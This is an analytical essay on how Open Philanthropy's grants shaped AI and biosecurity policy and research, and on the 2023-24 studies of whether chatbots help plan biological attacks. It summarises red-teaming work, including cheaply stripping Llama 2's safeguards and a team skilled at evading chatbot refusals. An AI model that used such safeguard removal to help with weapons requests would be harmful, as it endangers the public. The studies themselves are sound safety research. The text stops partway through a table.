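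Any influence on policy here would be indirect, through officials and voters who read the stories. The newspaper reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It did not compare them with articles by other AI reporters, who also write a great deal about safety and regulation, so the review can't show that the money changed the coverage. Many of the stories it lists concern chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use, rather than human extinction.

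The clearest conflict came at NBC, where a fellow reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics. One of those critics, the Future of Life Institute, helped to fund the fellow's salary, which NBC disclosed to its readers. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, says that fellows and newsrooms have "complete autonomy", and the newspaper gives no example of a donor changing a story. But NBC took on its fellow in the autumn of 2025, a month before announcing large layoffs, and newsrooms that are cutting staff keep reporters on the subjects that donors pay for.

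### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny's career shows how closely government and the funded think tanks are connected. Before founding CSET, Matheny ran a research agency for the US intelligence services. RAND's record of Matheny's later testimony to Congress also lists jobs at the National Security Council and the White House science office, and a seat on Schmidt's AI commission. Jeff Alstott worked at the same research agency and in the same two parts of the White House before directing RAND's technology and security centre, which Open Philanthropy helps to fund.

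In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published documents about another of these moves. While working in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan came on loan under the 1970 Act and became one of the main architects of the restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Moskovitz had invested in the company in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government.

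The documents also weaken the newspaper's case, because they show that the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's pay. Open Philanthropy had funded the think tank where Matheny got to know a future colleague, but taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. Buchanan said that the assignment had complied with every legal and ethical rule, that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts, and that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

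None of this contradicts the critics' broader point about networks. People hire those whose work they know, and a donor who funds most of a small field helps decide who becomes known. It would be much harder to show that another adviser would have left chip exports to China unrestricted, because both parties wanted to slow China's military use of AI and the first Trump administration had already restricted chip supplies to the Chinese company Huawei.

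### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on October 30, 2023. The parts that most alarmed its opponents were in Section 4. Companies training very large models had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Anyone with a very large cluster of AI chips had to report its location and computing power.

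RAND had access to the people writing the order. Shortly before the signing, Matheny told staff at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due the following week. That December, Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND described its part more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

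Cruz returned to the subject in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He demanded a detailed account of RAND's role and claimed that the order "captures all six" recommendations Alstott had given the Senate a year earlier. Readers can check this claim against the numbered recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023).

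| What Alstott recommended, September 19, 2023 | What the order did, October 30, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Make owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check their customers | Owners report clusters above a higher threshold. Officials were to draft rules for checking foreign cloud customers |
| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations from theft | Developers above the same threshold report what protection they have |
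| Require independent assessments, with the possibility of holding back unsafe models | Developers report their own test results. No power to hold back a model |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing similar in section 4 |
| Make sellers of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines check their customers | A screening framework that includes customer checks, tied to federal research money |
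| Require screening of DNA fragments longer than 50 base pairs | The same framework, with the technical details left to officials |

Cruz is roughly right about the topics, since the order covers five of Alstott's six subjects, but wrong about the substance, since it turns most of his requirements into reports. Alstott's third recommendation would have come close to a licensing system, and the order contains nothing similar. The order also set a looser threshold for clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. That was roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips at the time, five to ten times the size Alstott had proposed.

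The best evidence of shared authorship is the figure of 10^26 operations, which appears in both documents less than six weeks apart. The White House could have taken it from RAND, or both could have taken it from a wider discussion among the same few dozen specialists. Together with the report about drafts, though, it is good evidence that RAND's staff wrote part of what the president signed.

To judge whether that was improper, it helps to use a distinction that an AI researcher drew in an interview with Politico and that Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated. A think tank gives technical assistance when it helps an administration carry out its own priorities, and runs an "influence operation" when it supplies the priorities. The White House already had priorities. In July 2023, two months before Alstott testified, it had persuaded seven AI companies to promise security testing before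 release, better protection of their models and more sharing of information about risks. RAND's drafts may have determined only how the government asked for these things and the threshold at which it asked.

The evidence in the Cruz letter supports a stronger case than the letter makes. The letter calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is false, since the money comes mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. It devotes pages to an alleged censorship campaign. It also treats section 4 almost as if it were the whole executive order, although Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* counts 150 requirements in the full text. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* shows that many of these dealt with privacy, discrimination and jobs. Counting requirements understates RAND's importance a little, though, because section 4 placed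 the main duties on the companies that build the largest models.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, so the reporting duties lasted less than 15 months. An executive order is the quickest policy for an outside group to influence because it needs only one signature, but the next president can undo it just as quickly. Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complained in June that presidents had introduced and scrapped rules for advanced AI several times since 2023.

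By then Trump's officials had partly reversed course. The president signed an order asking AI companies to give the government early access to their models voluntarily. Beyer criticised the order as too weak in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order*. The administration had little sympathy for Open Philanthropy, so its interest in seeing powerful models before the public does suggests that the models themselves, and what they can do to computer networks, push governments in this direction whoever funds the think tanks.

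### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The two DNA recommendations have a longer history, which makes them a better test of what the grants changed. Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to the customer's sequence. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. The minimum length for screening matters because a buyer could order fragments too short to trigger a check and join them later.

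The federal government first recommended screening DNA orders in 2010, when the Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance for DNA companies. The department advised them to check their customers and to look for dangerous sequences in stretches of 200 base pairs. Open Philanthropy made its first biosecurity grant five years later, so the idea did not come from one of its grantees.

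Grantees did advocate screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative worked with the World Economic Forum on a global screening standard and published proposals in January 2020. Later that year the health department began revising its guidance, and it published the new version in October 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) records Alstott's testimony in September 2023 alongside Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Two of the three witnesses came from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded heavily. Alstott asked the senators to make screening compulsory for sequences longer than 50 base pairs.

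The executive order did not go that far, but it gave screening some force for the first time by directing officials to write a framework and make compliance a condition of federal research money. The White House science office published the framework in April 2024. Researchers with federal grants would have to buy from companies that screened their orders, at first in stretches of 200 base pairs and from October 2026 in stretches of 50. Alstott had asked for 50, but the health department's new guidance used the same number, so the match is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

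Trump's return disrupted this policy too, though less completely. In May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. But the administration, which had thrown out most of Biden's AI order, wanted to keep this part. Its AI Action Plan that July again called for federally funded institutions to use only DNA suppliers that screen.

A reasonable guess is that the grants helped keep specialists at work on a dull technical problem between 2015 and 2023, so that detailed proposals were ready when the White House wanted them. That may have brought the condition on research money forward by a few years, or made the rules stricter than those health officials would have written alone. The effect is hard to estimate more precisely because the government was already revising its guidance and some of the people it consulted were grantees.

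## Do the grants change what researchers study and conclude?

The specialists who worked on DNA screening might have written the same proposals whoever funded them. If a think tank takes a grant from Open Philanthropy and later publishes a report warning that AI will make biological attacks easier, the grant may have changed what it studied, what it concluded, or neither. The funder may have chosen the think tank because its staff already believed this. The staff may instead have had no strong view and taken up the subject because the grant would pay their salaries. Or they may have looked into it, found little evidence and written the warning anyway.

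To test whether the funder selects people who already agree with it, researchers would have to compare what successful and rejected applicants had written before they applied. Testing whether grants shift the topics people study would require comparing grantees' publications before and after a grant with those of similar researchers who never received one. To find out whether money changes findings, teams with different funders would have to study the same question. The evidence so far is mostly testimony, which seldom separates these three possibilities.

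### Pressure at Johns Hopkins

The most specific accusation comes from Nancy Connell, who worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security before moving to Rutgers University. In Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, she claimed that superiors at the center repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if that meant ignoring other topics. She said the explicit purpose was to win more grants from Open Philanthropy.

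A spokesperson for the center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016. The spokesperson added that the center did not work on existential threats and that Open Philanthropy had never paid it to do so.

The spokesperson's denial of working on existential risks doesn't address Connell's complaint, which was about catastrophic ones. A center could seek grants by calling every outbreak a potential catastrophe without ever mentioning extinction. The point about dates is stronger, because it suggests that Open Philanthropy picked a center that was already doing the work it wanted. But a center with a long-standing interest in pandemics can still drop its other subjects when a donor pays for pandemic work. Connell has called effective altruism a "cult" and isn't a neutral witness, but spoke on the record and from experience.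 Connell's account, if true, shows pressure on which topics staff studied and how they described them, but Connell did not say that anyone reversed a finding.

Specialists also have reasons to talk about catastrophe that are unrelated to this funder. *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017) traces predictions of catastrophic bioterrorism almost to the beginnings of bioethics and finds new warnings whenever a new biotechnology emerged.

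Several other biosecurity researchers told Politico that the money was pushing colleagues towards existential risks and away from problems with firmer evidence. One complained that Washington had skipped the research into whether there is any risk at all. They asked for anonymity because they feared losing grants or suffering retaliation, but none of them described a grant that a funder had withdrawn.

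Roel Dobbe, who studies systems safety at Delft University of Technology, stopped using the label "AI safety" because of the movement's influence, calling it "a tainted word". If enough sceptics do this, the average opinion in the field moves towards the funder's even if no one changes their mind.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that its interest in catastrophic risk was not "a dismissal of all other research". He acknowledged expert disagreement about the risks from AI and said the organisation had "no desire to paper over it".

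### "Democratising Risk"

The best-documented case of fear among researchers comes from inside the movement. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, published the paper "Democratising Risk". It criticised the study of existential risk for weak methods and for the dominance of one outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach. They wanted a wider range of people to have a say in how humanity deals with such risks.

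Cremer said writing the paper was the most draining work either author had done. More than 20 people reviewed drafts, and the published version was the 28th. According to Cremer, some senior scholars privately warned the pair that criticising the movement's central figures could cost people their Open Philanthropy funding, and some reviewers tried to stop the paper because they feared offending funders. Cremer said the pair did not know whether this fear was justified.

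The responses were friendlier than those warnings suggested. MacAskill offered to fund critical work on effective altruism and longtermism. Someone about to start a job at Open Philanthropy pointed out that the funder had regularly given grants to Cremer's institute, and found it inconceivable that one paper would end them. Kemp's centre did not appear in Open Philanthropy's database, so it had no grants from the funder to lose.

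Cremer largely agreed. The pair had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their arguments unconvincing, and Cremer's own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. Cremer argued that the problem lay lower down, with people who had some power over junior researchers' jobs and money and acted as if the funder would punish criticism.

Dependence on a dominant funder seems the most plausible explanation for self-censorship in the field. Even a perfectly tolerant funder can have this effect, because a researcher with only one likely source of money has little reason to find out how tolerant the funder is.

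Self-censorship is hard to measure. After FTX collapsed, a group of members anonymously published a long critique of the movement, saying that open critics risked their careers and their chances of funding. When readers asked for examples of critiques that fear had suppressed, the group replied that few existed because their authors had never published them. That reply is logically sound, but the group could have given it even if fear had suppressed nothing. A confidential survey of grantees would be more useful than another such exchange.

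### Anthropic and the political right

In late 2024 one insider, Oliver Habryka, claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work "even slightly right of center", and blamed Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, and had an interest in the matter because Lightcone could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money.

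A member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff called this exaggerated but conceded that Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy. The employee said that Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors, and that millions of dollars were available for them but good proposals were scarce. Good Ventures did fund groups that work with Republicans, including Horizon. The concession is better evidence than most of the testimony because it comes from the side with a reason to deny it. It also means that an applicant proposing such advocacy had to persuade a second donor after convincing the staff.

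Habryka also thought that grantees could criticise OpenAI safely by then, but took a risk if they told Anthropic that it was harming the world. An obvious reason for suspicion is that Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), a newsletter article that describes these ties, reports no evidence that they have influenced a grant. The Open Philanthropy employee answered the complaint with a list of staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies in public, but the list included two journalists the organisation had never funded.

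Another insider's complaint contradicts the critics in Washington. This person had seen Open Philanthropy try to restrain people who wanted to warn policymakers bluntly about very advanced AI, apparently because its staff considered them too inexperienced or too likely to do damage. A funder that simply wanted to spread alarm would be unlikely to do that. Connell and this insider may both be right. The money may draw people towards the funder's own position, leading biosecurity researchers to focus more on catastrophe and discouraging the most frightened AI researchers from saying that everyone will die.

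### What medicine has learned about sponsors

The *sponsorship effect* is the tendency of findings to favour whoever paid for them. Medicine has the best evidence on it, because companies and independent researchers often test the same products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Standard checks for poor methods did not account for the difference.

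Other figures look more dramatic, but they are odds ratios, which make differences sound larger than they are. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of the trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, against 80% of those it funded with others, a difference equivalent to an odds ratio of 2.9.

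None of these comparisons rules out selection. A company may pay mainly for trials of drugs that are good, or choose weak competitors to test them against. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

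Most of that gap came from selective publication. Trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added the unpublished ones. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had rigged the measurable features of the trials, such as doses or the choice of patients. If think tanks work in a similar way, their published research could overstate risk without anyone distorting a result, because reports that find a danger would be more likely to be published and promoted than reports that find none.

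### A funder with beliefs but no product

Wyeth made money when doctors prescribed Effexor, but Good Ventures sells nothing that becomes more valuable when a think tank reports that pandemics are dangerous. In principle, a funder that compares causes should even be glad to learn that a risk is small, since it could then spend the money on malaria. Its specialist staff and grantees have less reason to welcome that news because they could lose their jobs. Karnofsky worried about this incentive in 2016.

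Psychotherapy is a closer comparison than drugs, because strong belief in a treatment can go with favourable findings there even when no one has a drug to sell. Psychotherapy researchers often test a treatment that they invented, teach or believe in, which psychologists call *researcher allegiance*. Across thirty meta-analyses, the average correlation between allegiance and a favourable outcome was about 0.26, a moderate association. National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance* reports that treatment effects were 30% larger when a study's authors included a therapist with this allegiance.

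But the belief may come from the evidence. A therapist may favour a treatment because it works, a possibility that Munder, Flückiger and colleagues examine in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* Similarly, a researcher may have become worried about AI after reading the arguments, then looked for a funder who shared the worry. In that case, the agreement between grantee and funder would not be evidence of bias.

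No published study seems to have measured a sponsorship effect in AI safety or biosecurity research, and Oostrom's 49% figure for drug trials may not apply to these fields. Drug trials follow strict protocols and produce a numerical result. Policy reports depend far more on the author's judgment, so the bias could be larger. It could also be close to zero if funders only pick people who already agree with them.

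There is slightly more evidence about whether the grants change what researchers study. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on AI safety's direction, and connects technical problems in the field to older fears about superintelligence. For instance, it links research on harmful side effects to Bostrom's story of an AI that makes paperclips at any cost. The paper traces ideas, though, and these could have spread without the grants. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, found a broad range of motives and results that goes well beyond existential risk. So the money has not reduced the whole field to one subject, though think tanks in Washington could still be narrow even if the technical literature is broad.

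A proper study could start with the funding acknowledgements in papers. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) did this for gene editing and found that philanthropies concentrated their money on particular developments of the technology, while government agencies spread theirs more widely. Acknowledgements can't show what each grant contributed to a paper with several funders, but the same method would reveal whether Open Philanthropy's grantees study a narrower range of threats than government-funded researchers.

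### Grantees who reached sceptical conclusions

The harshest version of the charge that grants shape researchers' conclusions appears in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. The essay follows the citations on biological weapons in a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. That paper argued that some future AI models would be too dangerous for anyone to download freely. 1a3orn judged nearly all the evidence poor, noted that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the weak papers, and accused it of buying research that was "always going to give the same result".

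Research on AI and biosecurity does not always conclude that AI greatly increases catastrophic risk. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that a biological weapon of very high consequence has to spread geographically, be new to the people defending against it, and go through the ordinary stages of product development. Because it is hard to predict how a new organism will behave in the outside world, developing such a weapon would take a large programme as well as the intention to do harm, which a lone terrorist or a careless laboratory could not manage. On this view, AI would add little because the hardest steps depend on logistics and data from the real environment, which a model cannot supply. Montague therefore opposes broad limits on access to biotechnology and favours intelligence work to find large weapons programmes.

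The paper is an unusually good counterexample because Montague worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the center Connell accused, and Open Philanthropy had funded both. Montague's argument is theoretical, and Montague acknowledges at the start that data are missing, so the paper doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. But it does show that someone at institutions the funder supported could write against the usual conclusion. RAND's later experiment, which found no measurable benefit from chatbots in planning a biological attack, shows the same.

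Two sceptical results don't show how often grantees reach such conclusions or what happens to the findings afterwards. 1a3orn looked for discussion of Montague's paper on the movement's main forums and the Future of Humanity Institute's website, and found none. This resembles publication bias in drug trials, except that the paper was public and people who should have been interested ignored it. The neglect could have happened without any donor arranging it. One reader of the essay put more blame on the AI safety community's taste for exciting dangers than on its funders.

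Someone who had spent a year and a half at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy replied to *Propaganda or Science* that the funder almost never asked for particular work. This person could recall only one exception, a set of case studies on standards that Karnofsky had wanted. Other grantees accepted parts of the criticism. An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose experiments the essay criticised, agreed that none of the cited papers showed that current chatbots increased the risk. Grantees would be very unlikely to admit this under a post about their funder if they expected to lose their grants for it.

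Coefficient Giving's influence over what researchers study may be growing. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that a job advert from the funder in May 2026 described a move towards creating new grantees, in which staff would identify a gap, recruit a founder and help start the organisation. The funder could then shape what the organisation studies without having to instruct the founder.

### Remedies

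The easiest remedy is disclosure. Medical journals expect authors to declare who paid them, but AI policy has no common rule. One would help in the case of SaferAI, which grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no published conflict-of-interest policy at SaferAI. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but has also cut the company's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, so the ratings don't look like favours. Readers could judge that better if SaferAI listed these connections beside its scores.

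Disclosure only helps readers who know how far to discount what they read, and researchers can declare their funding more easily than their beliefs. National Elf Service notes that psychotherapy papers hardly ever report their authors' allegiances. Similarly, a think tank can disclose Open Philanthropy's funding in a footnote without mentioning that its own staff joined because they feared human extinction.

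Preregistration requires researchers to publish their question and method before they collect data, which makes an unwelcome result harder to hide. Leading medical journals began to require it in 2005, and Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect afterwards, although other practices in drug research were changing at the same time. Preregistration would suit experiments on whether chatbots help people plan attacks, but it can do little for a policy paper that collects no data.

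If there were several funders, a researcher turned down by one could apply to another. METR, which tests powerful AI models before release, has sought donors outside the usual network, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, but it still depends on AI companies for access to the models. More donors will help less if they share one outlook or if their fortunes come from the same few companies. Even the US National Science Foundation's AI safety programme was a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Cremer's proposals went further and included protection for whistleblowers, open funding decisions and money set aside for critics.

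The most promising idea for the dispute over biological weapons came from 1a3orn, who urged organisations that want new laws to pay their critics to join them in *adversarial collaborations*. Both sides design a study together and agree in advance what result would count against each of them. Neither the critic nor the funder can then easily dismiss the result. Secrecy is the main obstacle. The SecureBio employee pointed out that biosecurity researchers hold back some of their reasons because publishing them could help an attacker. Outsiders then can't tell whether the secret reasons are good, which makes it more important to include a sceptic who has seen them.

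## Was there evidence in 2023 that chatbots help people make biological weapons?

The claim that AI could help people make biological weapons entered policy papers in 2023. Comparing it with what researchers knew then is a good way to test whether the warnings went beyond the evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 defined a class of powerful AI models partly by the harm they could do. The first danger it listed was making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) pointed out to the Commerce Department.

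Researchers call the quantity in dispute *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as internet search. Suppose that teams with a chatbot and the internet write plans that score 5 out of 10. If similar teams with only the internet score 2, the uplift is three points. If they also score 5, it is zero. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if everyone in the study has a chatbot. They need a control group that does the same task without one, and they need to assign people at random so that neither group is more skilled from the start.

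No such comparison was public when Biden signed the order. In January 2024, OpenAI's staff looked for one and found only a study that RAND had published that month.

### The classroom and the hackathon

Much of the early concern came from a one-hour exercise in a course at MIT. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and gave general information about how a person might obtain them. The paper is based on each group's report of what it had learned.

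Soice and colleagues drew much stronger conclusions than their method supported. They wrote that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists credibly identify such agents. In their methods section, they called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and said it was not a rigorous set of experiments. All three groups had chatbots, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to know how much the chatbots helped. Nobody tested whether the participants could have acted on what they read. Soice and colleagues conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

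The paper names no funder. Two of its five authors worked at SecureBio, which had received about $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy did directly fund the next study, by an overlapping team, on *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) held a hackathon for 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants openly pretended to be terrorists who wanted the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which the team chose partly because most people now have some immunity to it. Participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the original and one that other developers had altered to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

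The original model almost always refused to help, and the altered one almost always tried. After one to three hours, no participant had all the information needed, though one came close.

The hackathon compared answers from two versions of a chatbot, the original and one with its safeguards removed. It showed that a company can't rely on its safeguards once it has released a model's parameters. The authors reported that removing them cost about $200, while training the model had cost millions. This is useful to anyone who writes rules on open-weight models. But the altered model could easily have been more helpful than the original and still less helpful than a search engine.

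The researchers also gave the model some help that a terrorist wouldn't have. When every participant had missed a fact, the researchers asked the altered model for it themselves, and it answered. They knew what to ask because they already had a checklist of the facts. They reported that the model could take a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could spot and ignore its mistakes, which a novice can't do.

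### Following the footnotes

1a3orn's essay *Propaganda or Science* came out soon after the hackathon. It applied two tests to the evidence on biological risk that the Centre for the Governance of AI had cited in its policy paper. The first was whether a person could get the same information elsewhere with little more trouble. The second was whether a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. Information is mostly not the obstacle to making nuclear weapons, for example, because refined uranium is much harder to get than a physics textbook.

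Some of the citations were only background on what AI can do in a laboratory. Others led to statements by AI companies, and the policy paper overstated at least one of these. It cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds, but OpenAI had said these compounds were already public.

Only two of the policy paper's citations looked like scientific work on whether chatbots add to the danger. One was the MIT exercise. The other was an essay with no experiment, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, in which Sandbrink (2023) wrote that language models "may lower the barriers to biological misuse". The policy paper also cited a statement from a biosecurity meeting, and both that statement and Sandbrink's essay cited the MIT exercise. That one-hour classroom exercise was the only experiment on biological weapons behind the several sources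 of concern in the footnotes.

1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic, which said that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. It concluded that, compared with the internet alone, a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker slightly in 2023 and probably a lot within two or three years. This at least addressed uplift, but Anthropic didn't publish the data or explain how it had made the comparison, so outsiders couldn't check its conclusion.

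The essay is persuasive about the citations but less fair to the paper that used them. 1a3orn presented the paper as an argument for banning powerful open-weight models. Commenters pointed out that, according to a footnote, the paper did not claim that existing models were already too risky. It asked developers to assess each model and hold it back if the risks outweighed the benefits. 1a3orn accepted that this distinction deserved more attention, but replied that the paper's factual claims were about models that might be a long way off, while its policies were supposed to start soon.

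That reply seems right. The policy paper cited the MIT exercise in a footnote to its statement that models too dangerous to release might include those that materially help people develop biological weapons. The statement is hard to dispute as a conditional, but the footnote makes it look as though someone had tested it.

### "Future models"

One author of the hackathon paper made a similar defence on the effective altruism movement's forum, writing that the central claim had never been that Llama 2 helped more than a search engine. The concern was about later models, and the author admitted that the paper had not made this clear enough. The revised version, from November 2023, stresses future models throughout and says that current ones "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which free release does more harm than good. According to one commenter, however, another author had argued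 that week that the release of Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth.

If the claim is about future models, it is unclear what evidence the hackathon adds. 1a3orn imagined a world in which nobody invented good internet search until 2020. Researchers there could give volunteers an early search engine, watch them find alarming facts, and call for restrictions on search, but most people would want to know more before agreeing.

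The forecast doesn't depend on the experiment. Chatbots that keep getting better at explaining science will probably get better at explaining dangerous science too, and Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that this had happened. But a legislator can't tell from this general argument when the danger will arrive or how large it will be. An experiment could have helped answer both questions, but the experiments of 2023 weren't designed to measure timing or size.

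### RAND adds a control group

RAND had started a better study by then. In its 2023 interim report, summarized in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, RAND found that chatbots could produce worrying text, but it left the question of their practical effect for later. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported the final results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*.

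The study used *red teams*, groups of researchers who play an attacker. Twelve main teams of three people had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two chatbots that RAND did not name. Eight experts scored the plans for biological and practical feasibility on a nine-point scale.

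The chatbot teams did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, averaging 3.30 against 3.52, and no plan came close to being workable. The 0.22-point gap was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05.

RAND's study is good evidence against a large uplift in planning, but only weak evidence against a small one. It had only 12 teams, so the result depends a lot on who was in each one. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, can be calculated from the scores that RAND published. It runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. Adding 0.8 points to the average internet-only plan would bring it to 4.3, still far below the 7 that counted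 as satisfactory on RAND's scale.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged the problem, estimating that their study could detect a difference of about one point and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. That estimate looks too low, because the sample usually has to grow with the square of the precision wanted, which here means about twenty times as many teams.

The study also provides little evidence about novices, who were the main worry in the executive order. RAND wanted each of its main teams to have at least one member with experience in biology. It added two teams with little knowledge of either biology or chatbots. Both had a chatbot, and they finished last and third from last among all 15 teams. But like the MIT exercise, the study had no novice team with only the internet for comparison, and the two teams might have done even worse without a chatbot.

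The last of the 15 teams consisted of people who were good at getting around a chatbot's safeguards. It got the highest score, although fewer experts judged its plan and it skipped a round of discussion that had lowered everyone else's marks. Judging from the chat logs and interviews, the team seems to have succeeded by reading academic papers carefully, so its score is not strong evidence that safeguards were hiding a real danger.

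Both chatbots in the study still had their safeguards, and one refused many detailed questions. A commenter on the effective altruism forum objected that the result might not apply to an open-weight model, since anyone could remove its safeguards. The authors had noted the same gap, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND drew a broader conclusion when it published the study. It concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, although the study had tested only planning.

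RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, which may have included money from Open Philanthropy.

### OpenAI's trial

The same month, OpenAI published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Half of its 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to also use its own model, GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that had also worked on RAND's study, wrote five research tasks. Its experts scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

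Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists who had GPT-4, and by 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant by the standard OpenAI applied. OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three false positives among 50, so OpenAI used a stricter threshold for each comparison. It noted in a footnote that the difference would have counted as significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

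The correction is standard practice, but it makes a real effect easier to miss. OpenAI argued that the usual rules suit a laboratory trying to avoid false discoveries, while missing a danger is the greater concern for an early warning system. It also said that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. Its headline finding of "at most a mild uplift" is a little too confident, because the mild uplift in the trial could have been chance, and a moderate one would also have been hard to distinguish from chance.

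The larger gain among the biologists is also hard to interpret. They used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the biologists'. The biologists may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their model refused less often. If the safeguards explain the difference, RAND's result and OpenAI's could both be right.

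| Study | Participants | Internet-only group | Safeguards | Funding |
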